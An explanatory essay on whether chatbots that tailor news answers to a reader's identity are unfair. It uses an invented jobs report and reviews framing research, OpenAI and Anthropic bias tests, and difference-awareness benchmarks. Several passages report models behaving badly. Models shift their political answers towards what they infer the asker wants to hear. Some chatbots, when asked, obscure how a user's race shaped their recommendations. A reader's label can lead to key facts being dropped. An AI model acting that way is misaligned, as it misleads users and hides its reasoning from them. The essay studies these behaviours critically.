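# When AI systems explain the same news differently to different groups: whether it is unfair, and why automated scores cannot decide

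## How an answer to the news can vary with its reader

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text, and it produces the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent worldwide, and only 4 percent of active users regularly click through to the original sources, according to the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, as cited in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

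A chatbot, unlike a newspaper, writes a new answer each time someone asks about an event. The answer depends on everything in the conversation, including anything that indicates who the reader is, so two people who ask about the same event can get different accounts of it. Part of the difference is chance, since a model can produce different text from the same prompt. The part that comes from what the conversation states or suggests about the reader is audience-conditioned variation. People who study these systems disagree about when this variation is unfair. Some want the same answer for everyone, some want answers that fit the reader, and some accept differences only where there is a good reason for them.

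### An invented jobs report

The following example and its figures are invented. A country's statistics office publishes its jobs report for May. Employers added 40,000 jobs, about half as many as in April. Unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent. Average pay was 3.6 percent higher than a year earlier. Hospitals and care homes did most of the hiring, while shops and restaurants cut staff and the government cut 12,000 jobs. State pensions in this country rise each year in line with average pay.

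Four people ask a chatbot about the report: a student, a pensioner, a conservative and a Muslim. The student's answer leads with shops and restaurants, where students often find part-time work. The pensioner's answer is short and centres on the pay figure, because the next pension increase depends on it. The conservative's answer leads with the cut in government posts and blames taxes for the slow hiring. The Muslim reader's answer opens with a paragraph on interest-free banking, which has nothing to do with the report. (The four groups overlap. The student may be a Muslim and the pensioner a conservative, and an answer built on one label misses the others.)

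Several different things vary here:

| What varies | How it could look in the four answers |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and length | The pensioner gets four short sentences, the student six paragraphs with terms like "seasonally adjusted" |
| Choice of facts | Restaurant jobs for the student, government posts for the conservative |
| Causes named | Taxes for the conservative, high interest rates for the student |
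| Consequences stressed | The next pension increase, or fewer summer jobs |
| Advice | The student should apply early; nobody else gets a suggestion |
| Tone | "Worrying" for the student, "steady" for the pensioner |
| Truth | One answer puts unemployment at 4.2 percent and leaves the others at 4.4 |

The last row differs from the rest because four answers can differ in every other respect and all be true. But any adequate answer must also include a factual core, the facts about the event that every reader needs. Here that would be at least the number of new jobs and the rise in unemployment. If the conservative's answer leaves out the rise in unemployment, the answer is inadequate even if every sentence in it is correct.

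### Framing

Much of what the table lists is framing. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) explains that a writer frames an event by selecting parts of it and making them "more salient" (easier to notice, understand and remember) than the rest, so that the text favours one definition of the problem, one cause, one moral judgement or one remedy. A frame need not contain all four. The conservative's answer has a problem (weak hiring) and a cause (taxes), but no remedy, such as tax cuts. Entman gave omissions as much weight as inclusions, since people can hardly weigh a rival explanation they never see. Omissions are also hard to spot in a chatbot's answer, because each reader sees only one version.

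Political scientists distinguish two kinds of framing. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) defines equivalency framing as putting the same fact in different but logically equal words, such as 5 percent unemployment or 95 percent employment. In emphasis framing, the speaker stresses different considerations, each of which may be relevant. *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026) gives the example of a large protest, which journalists can cover as lost business, a matter for the police, or a move in the next election. In the jobs report, choosing between "4.4 percent out of work" and "95.6 percent in work" is equivalency framing, because both are shares of the people who have a job or want one. Telling one reader about pensions and another about summer jobs is emphasis framing.

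Wording alone can greatly change people's choices. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman and Druckman both retell, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22 percent did. A change of scale can have a similar effect, as when 40,000 jobs in May is described as about 1,300 a day. But *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) adds that logically equal phrases may still carry different information, because a speaker's choice between them hints at the speaker's own view.

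*Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (Sobhy, 2026) draws a related distinction in an audit of 902,111 headlines from 25 French news outlets. A headline in which migrants "invade" instead of "arrive" frames by wording. An outlet that fills four in five headlines with crime stories about particular groups frames by selection, however neutral its language. Outlets that stood out on one measure tended to stand out on the other, but this overlap left nearly half of the variation between outlets unexplained. The audit did not cover chatbots, but a chatbot's answer can also combine calm wording with lopsided content.

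### How a reader's identity reaches the model

An identity cue is anything in a conversation, stated or implied, that signals which group the reader belongs to. The plainest cue is a direct statement. In *GPF-LIVENEWS*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave 23 commercial models fresh BBC and Reuters stories with prompts that begin "I am Y", where Y is one of 42 labels, such as Student, Senior Citizen, Conservative or Muslim. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking about the news. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) points out that in ordinary use the cue is more often a name from the account data or an earlier conversation.

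Memory features can give a chatbot many more sources of information about the reader. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for personal answers. ChatGPT may also use the account name. If someone asked about Ramadan timetables in spring, ChatGPT could therefore have a cue about their religion when they ask about unemployment in June, even if they don't mention religion that day. Memory can also shape ChatGPT's web searches, so two readers might get answers based on different articles. A list below the answer shows some of what ChatGPT used, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor.

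A model can also receive the same details about a reader all at once or in pieces. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) describes a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia to a model either as a block of labelled attributes or through a chat in which he mentions his age, job and schooling while asking which certificates would raise his pay.

A system can also pick up cues without being given any facts about the reader, for example from the dialect or language of a question. In speech, the voice can hint at age and gender. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, found that the eight speech models they tested could often identify both, gender more easily than age. Wording can also be a cue. Someone who asks why "big government" is still killing jobs gives a political cue without naming a party. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term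 implicit personalisation for cases where a model infers a user's background from such cues and adjusts its answer. Shifting the answer towards what the question suggests the user already believes is sycophancy.

These ways of signalling a reader's group are not interchangeable. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four of them, using 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for health, salary or legal advice. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and also signalled Black identity through African American Vernacular English. They measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated the shifts (a correlation of 1 means that two sets of shifts follow exactly the same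 pattern). The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 under the same type of cue, while the shifts for the same group correlated at about 0.66 under different types, so the type of cue mattered more than the group. The models gave only a yes, a no or a salary figure, and the prompts were not about news, so the numbers may not carry over to a long explanation of a jobs report. They are still a good reason to doubt any general claim about "how a model treats Muslims" that is based on only one type of cue.

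### What the reader asked for

The same tailoring can suit one question and intrude on another. If the pensioner asks what the report means for her, a good answer includes the pension rule. But when she asks what was in the report, she is asking for the factual core, and her age has no obvious bearing on it.

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) examined the gap between what users want and who they are. The researchers asked seven chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods. Some prompts stated the user's race directly, as in "keep in mind, I am Black", which a listener would normally take as a request to consider it. Others revealed race only indirectly, through dialect or by mentioning an organisation or pastime associated with a group. Direct statements changed the recommendations most, though much less for White users than for others.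 Mentions of associated organisations or pastimes also changed them consistently, while dialect changed them slightly and only some of the time. When the researchers asked the chatbots whether race had influenced the recommendations, the replies tended to obscure its influence. Users who reveal their race only indirectly can therefore get a tailored answer without asking for one, and they have no reliable way to find out.

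Ambilduke and colleagues count tailoring to age or gender as desirable only when the user explicitly requests it. They note that other tests reward models for tailoring unasked, so the same behaviour can count as personalisation in one test and stereotyping in another. (Stereotyping means assuming that a belief about a group is true of an individual.) However, it isn't always clear whether a user is requesting tailoring. Someone who writes "I'm a student, what was in the jobs report?" may want to know what the report means for students, or may just be mentioning that they are one.

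Haque and colleagues used only "for me" prompts. Their seven templates cover how a story affects the reader or the reader's community, what its significance is, how to interpret it in light of the reader's values, which of its policies touch the reader's life, how the reader should feel, and whether the story reinforces stereotypes about people like the reader. A standing instruction directed the models to describe the impact on demographic groups. These prompts call for answers that vary by reader, and the researchers warn that the "I am Y" form may encourage too much variation. Their results are much stronger evidence of how models tailor answers when asked to than of what happens when a reader only wants to know the news.

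### Harmful, appropriate, justified

A program computes an automated score of variation to measure how much answers to the same question differ in content or emotional tone. The score does not show whether those differences are good or bad.

Haque and colleagues leave it to people to decide whether a difference is harmful, appropriate or justified. A single answer can fit more than one of these descriptions, or none.

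A difference is harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it, whether that is the reader or other people whom the reader goes on to hire, avoid or vote about. The natural comparison is with the answer the same reader would have got if the model had no identity cue. A difference is appropriate if it fits the request and the setting. For example, a children's news site and a stockbroker's research service call for different answers to the same question. A difference is justified if there is a reason for it good enough to defend to the people it affects, including those who got the other version. People disagree about what makes a reason good enough. One strong candidate is material impact, the actual effect of an event on a reader's money, rights, health, safety or choices. Tonneau and colleagues could set such reasons aside because they picked questions whose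 right answer does not depend on race or gender. That is not possible with the jobs report, because a slump in restaurant hiring matters more to the student than to the pensioner.

Suppose the student asks what the report means for her, reads that part-time work is getting scarce, and stops looking for a summer job she would have found. The answer has left her worse off. But it was what she asked for, and anyone could openly tell her the reason for it, which is that students depend on the jobs that are disappearing.

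The conservative asks for the report in terms of his values, and the answer he gets leaves out the rise in unemployment. That answer may fit his request exactly, but it is hard to think of a reason he would accept for withholding a figure that every other reader received. Whether the omission harms him depends on what he does next.

The Muslim reader asks only what happened, and gets the paragraph on interest-free banking. It doesn't fit her request, and nothing in the report supports it. Skipping it takes her ten seconds, so the harm may be close to nil this once, but it could seem greater to someone who gets such a paragraph every time she asks about the news.

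The pensioner might ask for a single sentence and get a second one telling her that the pay figure will set her next pension increase. That is more than she asked for, but she would probably be glad to know it.

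## The case for the same answer whoever asks

Invariance is the standard that answers should not change with the reader's group. Under it, the student, the pensioner, the conservative and the Muslim reader would all get the same facts and causes in an account of the jobs report, with roughly the same emphasis, though the wording could differ. The pensioner could still find out what the report means for her pension, but she would have to ask.

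### Why the reader's group should not matter

Readers have an equal claim to the facts. The statistics office publishes its figures for the whole country, and the conservative, like everyone else, pays taxes for them and uses them when deciding how to vote. If a model leaves the rise in unemployment out of his answer alone, he is less informed than the other three only because of his label. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives a related reason for treating political views evenly. It argues that a model that unfairly favours some views fails to respect users' independence or help them form their own judgments. The wording can still differ between readers, so giving a plainer version to someone who stumbles over "seasonally adjusted" would not violate their equal claim to the facts.

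Citizens also need a common account of events to argue about. Suppose the student reads that high interest rates slowed hiring, while the conservative reads that taxes did. When they argue about what the government should do, they start from different explanations without knowing it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) warn that users with opposing views could receive systematically different accounts of the same issue, which might reinforce existing divisions. They did not test whether this happens to users. Newspapers have always offered rival accounts too, but each paper gives all its readers the same one, and anyone can buy a rival paper.

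A group label is often a poor guide to an individual's circumstances. If three in ten students in the invented country work in shops or restaurants, an answer that leads with those jobs is wrong for the other seven. The argument is weaker for labels that make the relevant fact almost certain. Nearly every pensioner draws a pension, so a sentence about the next pension increase is a safe guess, unlike a paragraph on interest-free banking.

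Finally, readers cannot notice what is missing from an answer that only they saw. When a newspaper leaves something out, other readers, rival editors and the people in the story can spot it and complain. The conservative is the only reader of his answer, and he doesn't know that it left out an unemployment figure. He can't count on the chatbot to tell him either, because the chatbots that Kantharuban and colleagues questioned often obscured the influence of race on their recommendations. This is an argument against hidden differences, and it would lose much of its force if the answer opened with a note that the model had picked these facts for a conservative reader.

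### How OpenAI states the standard

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes a form of invariance. For objective questions, the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. If the user adds an opinion, the model may acknowledge it or empathise, but should not change its stance just to agree. On topics with several significant views, the model should present the strongest arguments for each, giving more attention to views that have wider acceptance and better evidence. It must not steer users towards its own agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints".

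A separate fairness rule requires models to ignore irrelevant details about people. In OpenAI's example, a model marking identical proofs of Pythagoras's theorem from two students, Mike and Maria, must give both the same mark.

OpenAI does not let users or outside developers override the fairness rule. Only an explicit instruction can override the rules on objectivity and on agreeing with users, while tone and style can adapt to hints in the conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity should not "quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit instruction keeps any change visible. So a conservative who asks for a conservative reading of the jobs report can have one, while a conservative who only mentions his politics should get the same facts as everyone else. ChatGPT's personalisation may not override the objectivity rule either, so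 what the chatbot remembers about a reader may change its manner but not its factual account.

The rules still allow some answers to depend on the reader. In one of OpenAI's approved examples, a user asks for the roster of "the giants", a name that several teams share, and the model answers with the San Francisco baseball team because its memory shows that the user is a fan. A bigger gap is that companies building their own products on OpenAI's models may instruct a model to argue one side of a political question. OpenAI acknowledges that the person using the product may not know. A news app could slant every answer this way, and its readers would again not see what was left out.

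The document keeps changing. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This guidance applies directly to loaded questions about the news, such as why "big government" is still killing jobs.

It also sets a target that the models do not always meet. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations that cover the text-based rules. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. These averages cover everything from safety to following a developer's instruction to reply only in haiku, so they are weak evidence about objectivity. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test gives unimportant rules as much weight as important ones.

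### Two tests of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a more specific test, with about 500 questions on 100 political and cultural topics. Each topic has five questions, which run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On the US border, for example, the charged liberal question complains of "racist border militarization", the neutral one asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, and the charged conservative one begins by declaring that the country is being invaded. A model, GPT-5 Thinking, then graded each answer between 0 and 1, where 1 is very biased, after checking it for five kinds of bias. The examples in the right-hand column are invented:

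| Kind of bias | What the grader looks for | How it could look in an answer about the jobs report |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political view, beyond correcting facts | Putting the user's phrase "big government" in mocking quotation marks |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the user's slant | "Yes, taxes are strangling this country" |
| Personal political expression | Giving political opinions as the model's own | "I think the government should cut taxes" |
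| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate view and omitting others, unasked | Naming taxes as a cause of weak hiring, but not interest rates |
| Political refusal | Declining to discuss politics without a valid reason | Refusing to say whether taxes affect hiring |

The models stayed close to objective on neutral and slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions pulled the answers furthest. When bias appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation, while refusals and invalidation were rare. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. (OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and both GPT-5 models from ChatGPT.)

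OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of answers showed any sign of political bias. The count includes answers on nonpolitical topics such as recipes and spreadsheets, and OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how seldom people ask politically slanted questions. It doesn't give the rate for people who ask about political news.

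The principle behind the test is that objectivity should not depend on the slant of the question. A model may mirror the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts must remain neutral. The test checks this only indirectly, because the grader scores each answer by itself. A model could tell a liberal and a conservative about different parts of the jobs report and pass both times. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, though models usually need it to answer questions about that morning's news.

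Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair came from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

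A model can be even-handed in this sense without giving balanced answers, because it can score well by arguing equally hard for whichever side the user requests. The researchers separately measured how often an answer acknowledged the other side's arguments, and the highest rate was 46 percent, for Claude Opus 4.1. Arguing equally hard for either side is fair to both, and reasonable when someone asks for a persuasive essay, but each user may still see only one side.

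The score also depends on the grader and on what it looks for. GPT-5, as a second grader, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes some of the disagreement to pairs that GPT-5 passed even though one answer sounded helpful and neutral without engaging with the request. Anthropic also concedes that very different measures of political bias are possible and might give different results. The topic matters politically to developers too. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic has kept a section on even-handedness in a later system card, a report that developers publish on a model's safety tests.

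Both tests change what the user asks. Invariance is about whether two people who ask the same thing get the same answer, so a direct test has to change only the person asking.

### The problem of the neutral baseline

Invariance, the requirement that everyone get the same answer, is open to the charge that it ignores real differences between readers. It also leaves open what that answer should be. Someone must still decide whether the account of the jobs report opens with the 40,000 new jobs or with the rise in unemployment. If no such choice is neutral, every reader will get an answer with the same slant.

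Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, give reason to doubt that a model's answer is neutral when the model has no information about the reader. In April 2026 they put questions from three political surveys to six models and collected 30,990 responses. Some prompts contained only the question. Others began with a sentence in which the asker spoke "as a conservative Republican" or "as a progressive Democrat" and asked for the model's view. For 500 questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most, they checked which group's actual survey answers each model's responses resembled more.

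All six models leaned left when they weren't told who was asking. The share of questions on which they sided with Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points when the asker was conservative and rose by 10 to 17 points when the asker was progressive. The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left when measured by how far the answers moved instead of how many switched sides.

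On the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. Without any stated asker, the models picked the answer that Democrats favour 75 percent of the time and the one Republicans favour 11 percent of the time:

| Who asks | Questions on which the model sided with Democrats | How often the model reported that the asker wanted the Democrats' answer |
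|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe an asker the prompt had not identified, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. They conclude that a prompt with no identity cue is not neutral, because the models still respond as if to a particular kind of person. Introducing the asker as a university researcher hardly changed the answers, which fits this conclusion.

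This is good evidence that models partly fit their default answers to an assumed asker, though some of the details are less certain. The shift for progressives is small partly because a model that already sides with Democrats on 75 percent of questions can rise by only 25 points. The researchers acknowledge that a model's report of what an asker wants may not reveal what produced its answer. Telling a model that the asker is conservative may also work partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for the conservative. But that correlation of 0.80 is based on only six models.

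Even the surveys aren't neutral. The researchers used two Pew Research Center surveys and a popular quiz called the Political Compass Test. By their count, the quiz has 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones, so someone who tends to agree with whatever they read would score slightly to the right.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that the wording of a question can have some of the same effect on a model's answer as a statement of the user's identity. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, though not every topic in every country. For each topic they wrote matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The terms are not exact synonyms, but the matched questions were about the same policy.

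Changing the words reversed the side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed models. Reversals were much more common in multiple-choice pairs (24 percent for open-weight models and 7.3 percent for closed ones) than in pairs with written answers (9.8 and 1.2 percent). News answers are written, so the written-answer figures are more relevant, but they are also rougher because three of the ten tested models had to judge which side each answer took. With a single judge, the open-weight rate ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent. Among individual models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9 percent.

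Loaded assumptions had a larger effect than loaded terms. For instance, the researchers introduced some questions about immigration by mentioning pressure on public services and others by mentioning economic growth. Across all models and formats, opposite assumptions moved the answers 1.14 points apart on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for opposite terms. Part of that gap may arise because models respond to the assumption, as a person would if asked about public services.

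The same researchers also kept the questions fixed and added short biographies of the user, covering 2,700 combinations of political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Ideology mattered most in every model they analysed. Answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models, and by 0.61 and 0.68 points in Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The other attributes had small and inconsistent effects. The researchers left Gemini out of this comparison because it gave usable answers to only 59 percent of the prompts. Gemini also failed to answer conservatives more often than liberals, which is a difference in treatment too.

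Both studies found that a stated ideology moves a model's political answers, but they differ on which direction is easier. In the second study, loaded words and assumptions moved answers 0.74 points from the survey baseline towards the side that liberals tend to favour, and 0.23 points towards the other side. That fits poorly with the idea that models' default answers are already so far left that they can hardly move further left. The studies used different questions and cues, so both results may be right, but neither supports a general rule that models accommodate conservatives more than liberals.

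Both studies also measured opinions. A model that tells a liberal it supports a policy and tells a conservative it opposes the policy may still give both the same unemployment rate. The results therefore give more direct reason to worry about the causes, judgements and remedies in a news answer than about its figures.

### Approximate neutrality

Defenders of invariance can reply that developers can get closer to neutrality without fully reaching it. "Unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent" is more neutral than "unemployment surged", even if mentioning unemployment first is still a choice. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took their baseline questions from national election surveys because the survey writers try to avoid partisan terms and assumptions. They call this the closest available approximation to a neutral baseline. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity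 did not score zero for bias on its own test, but the company could still use the test to tell better models from worse ones.

A small experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel also supports the defenders. They introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing homework or a retiree, and compared the answers with those given when no asker was described. The student made almost no difference. The other two moved the answers to the right by a little over 0.03, compared with a shift of 0.47 for the conservative Republican. Models seem to give a fairly narrow range of answers to people who don't announce their politics. The default lies within that range or slightly to its left, so it is a reasonable starting point even if it isn't neutral.

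Readers can help find the remaining slant. Researchers asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected about 180,000 judgements. People, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers prompted models to be more neutral, people saw less slant and were, on average, more interested in using the model again.

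The neutral prompt seems to have reduced perceived slant by adding ambivalent words, but a phrase like "some economists argue" can make an answer sound fairer without restoring a missing fact. Still, agreement from people on both sides is better evidence than a developer's own opinion of its model. The same research found that models are poor at predicting whether people will see another model's answer as biased, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's and Anthropic's automated graders.

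Comparing two readers' answers is enough to show that answers depend on the reader, even without a neutral answer to measure them against. If the student's answer includes the rise in unemployment and the conservative's doesn't, the model has treated them differently. A neutral baseline matters when deciding which of the two answers should change. It also matters when someone judges harm by comparing an answer with what the same reader would have got without any identity cue, because the model may have written the answer without a cue for an imagined academic.

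So the objection limits what invariance can achieve but doesn't defeat it. It applies least to the basic facts, because a developer can give everyone the same figures for jobs and unemployment without settling any political argument. Explaining the causes is harder. Whether an answer names taxes, interest rates or both, it involves a judgement about which explanations deserve space. Invariance would apply the developer's judgement to millions of people at once, which would give one company a lot of influence. A mistake would reach everyone, though anyone could find it by asking the same question.

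## The case for fitting the answer to the reader

Adaptation is the standard that answers should change where readers' situations or needs differ. Its defenders can point to the pensioner, who under invariance has to ask what the jobs report means for her pension. She may not ask unless she already knows that pensions rise with average pay, so the readers who would gain most from that explanation are the least likely to request it.

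### Why one answer may not suit everyone

The same event has different consequences for different people, such as a larger pension for one reader and perhaps a lost summer job for another. These consequences are facts about the event, just as the unemployment rate is. Someone who favours adaptation can agree that every reader should get the factual core and still want the rest of the answer to cover how the news affects that reader.

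An answer written for "everyone" also tends to suit a particular kind of reader. Its writer has to decide which terms to explain and which consequences to mention. If the answer leaves "seasonally adjusted" unexplained and ends with the effect on share prices, it serves an investor better than a student. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, point out that treating all users the same assumes a "default" or "neutral" response that works for all of them. Some of the people they surveyed wanted a system to write "correct" English. In the United States that may mean General American English, which the researchers link to mainly white perspectives.

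*Alignment by Stereotyping* found that models' answers still reflected the values of a default culture when the models received no details about the user. If news answers work the same way, even an untailored answer will fit some readers better than others.

Fitting an explanation to the reader also makes it easier to understand. A retired statistician and a first-year student need different explanations of the same unemployment figure, and a teacher who gave both the same one would explain it badly to at least one of them.

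### How speakers design for an audience

*Language style as audience design* (Bell, 1984) argues that speakers choose their style mainly in response to the people who hear them. Its best evidence comes from New Zealand public radio, where the same four newscasters read the news on two stations, one with a higher-status national audience and the other with a local one. All four softened the "t" between vowels more often on the local station, so that "writer" sounded like "rider". The speakers, studios and news were the same, so the audience was the most plausible explanation.

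Speakers can also adjust to individuals. Using another linguist's recordings of a travel agent in Cardiff, Bell calculated that with clients from lower occupational classes, the agent moved on average about 55 percent of the way from her usual pronunciation to theirs. Bell's later textbook, *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, connects this with the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who held that speakers anticipate a listener's response and consider the background the listener will bring to understanding them. Anticipating a listener in this way is closer to what a good explainer does than matching pronunciation is.

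Audience design describes how people talk, though, and it doesn't follow that they should talk that way or that a chatbot should copy them. The radio newscasters also changed their pronunciation but kept the news the same, which a defender of invariance could accept. Bell applied his theory to larger choices too, including which language to speak, but it deals much more with how to phrase a fact than with which facts to include.

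Speakers also get their audiences wrong. In one experiment that Bell describes, Thai speakers shifted towards Chinese-influenced vowels when they talked to an ethnic Chinese person who spoke standard Thai. In New York, staff at three department stores spoke differently to the same linguist, apparently because they had their own store's usual customers in mind. And listeners can find too much adjustment patronising.

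Broadcasters have to consider people beyond the intended audience. Bell's example is Jimmy Carter's 1976 interview with *Playboy*, in which his remarks about lust suited the interviewer but offended many voters who would never have bought the magazine. Usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer, so it can fit that person far more closely than a broadcast could.

### Local angles

Journalists adapt the content of the news as well as its style. One common way is localising, which means reporting how a national story affects the people who read their paper. Cross (2015), in *How to localize state, national and international stories in community journalism*, advised small newspapers to cover how broader issues affect local people, many of whom probably got their national news only from television. The Center for Health Journalism's *Five tips on how to localize big national stories* (2015)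 tells reporters to look for what will be most relevant to their own readers, for example in national data on nursing homes. Service journalism also gives practical advice, such as how to claim a new benefit.

If a restaurant chain is closing its branches in a town, the local newspaper can lead its report on the national job figures with those closures. Few people would call that unfair to the town's pensioners, even though most of them no longer work.

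Localising a story takes work, however. The National Press Foundation's *How to Find Local Stories In National and World News* warns that the local story often isn't evident in the places reporters usually look. NBCU Academy's *Why Journalists Need to Report on the Local Impact of National News* quotes a housing reporter who had just moved from Chicago to San Diego and depended on colleagues for the local context. A model told only that its reader is a Muslim has much less information than a local journalist, who at least knows where the audience lives.

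### Difference awareness

A model can't adapt an explanation well to its readers unless it recognises that an event affects groups differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research has discouraged models from doing this by treating almost any difference between groups as bias. They asked Claude whether the army could require John to do more push-ups than Mary, and told it not to rely on gender stereotypes. Claude replied that both would face the same standard, which the researchers considered legally wrong. Given a similar instruction, Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, to play the last emperor of China.

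They use the term difference awareness for a model's ability to recognise differences between groups and treat the groups differently where that is right. To test it, they distinguish three types of benchmark (a standard set of test questions for models):

- A descriptive benchmark asks about facts, such as which religious groups face persecution in a given country.
- A normative benchmark asks for a value judgement, such as who should get a loan, so its makers need to say which values they are assuming.
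- A correlation benchmark looks for associations, such as the jobs a model names when it completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". It leaves open whether the answers should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

The distinction between descriptive and normative questions is useful for news. The pension rule determines whether the pay figure affects pensioners or students more, so that question is descriptive. A model could tell each reader what the report changes for them without taking a position on the normative question of whether the government should help restaurant workers before civil servants.

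Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and counted 32 that reward a model for ignoring group differences. More than half were correlation benchmarks. Only three of the 37 required a model to recognise differences and also made clear whether they were testing facts or values. (The figure of 32 seems to count parts of benchmarks, since three of the 37 appear in two categories. Going by the researchers' own list, it should be 30 of 37, which hardly changes the point.)

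They then built eight benchmarks of their own, with 2,000 questions each and 16,000 in total:

| Type | Subject | Example of a difference the model should recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Religion | One of two countries has a larger share of Christians |
| Descriptive | Occupation | Some groups hold more than their share of a particular US job |
| Descriptive | Law | A synagogue hiring a director to plan its policies may consider only Reform Jews |
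| Descriptive | Asylum | Protestants from Mexico have a better claim of religious persecution than Catholics |
| Normative | Harmful assumptions | It is worse to assume that a man in a wheelchair couldn't follow a discussion than to assume it of a man with a briefcase |
| Normative | Offensive phrases | A joke about Africans needing loans to buy food does more harm than the same joke about Europeans |
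| Normative | Affirmative action | Employers should make more effort to recruit Black management analysts |
| Normative | Cultural appropriation | A white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet in a costume contest, while a Lakota tribal member need not |

In each benchmark, 1,000 questions call for telling two groups apart and 1,000 call for treating them the same. Many of the questions are rewordings of the same scenario. The legal benchmark, for instance, has 66 scenarios of each kind, each phrased about 15 ways. The model always chooses between one group, the other group and "no difference".

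Two scores summarise the results. Suppose a model gives these invented answers:

| | One group | The other group | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions where the groups differ | A = 600 (correct) | B = 100 | C = 300 |
| 1,000 questions where they don't | D = 120 | E = 80 | F = 800 (correct) |

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model gets right:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C) = 600 / 1,000 = 0.60

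CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, falls when the model also sees differences where there are none:

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E) = 600 / (600 + 120 + 80) = 0.75

Random guessing scores about one third on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model that always picked a group, and picked the right one whenever there was one, would score a perfect 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware, because it would also pick a group in the 1,000 questions where it shouldn't. Neither score separates choosing the wrong group (B) from missing the difference (C). That could matter for news, since telling the student that the pay figure sets her pension seems worse than leaving pensions out.

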